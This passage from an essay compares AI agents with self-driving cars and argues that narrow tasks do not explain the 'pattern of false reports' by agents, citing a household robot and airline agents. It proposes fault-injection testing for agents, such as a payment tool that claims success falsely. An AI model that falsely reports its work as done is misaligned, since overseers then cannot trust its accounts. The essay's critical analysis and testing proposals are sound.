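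Another objection is that the comparison is unfair because a car does one thing, while people ask agents to do almost anything. Engineers can spend years studying how a drive can go wrong, but nobody can do that for every task a coding agent might receive. This gives car companies an advantage, which probably explains much of why cars have well-developed fallbacks.

Differences in how narrow the tasks are do not explain the pattern of false reports. The household robot's swap was narrower than any taxi ride, and the airline agents handled a short list of requests. Driving is also less narrow than it sounds. A robotaxi has to deal with dark traffic lights, hand signals from police officers and patrol cars weaving across a freeway, and Waymo's cars had trouble with all three.

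The objection is more useful as advice on deploying agents. A company can give an agent a defined set of jobs, much as carmakers define the roads and weather a car can handle. Before deployment, the company can test the agent at the edges of that set and with deliberate faults, as Regulation No. 185 will require for cars. For a refund agent, that would mean testing it with a payment tool that returns an error, one that returns nothing, and one that reports success without moving any money. The third fault would be the hardest to catch, because the agent would have to look up the payment afterwards to recognise the failure.
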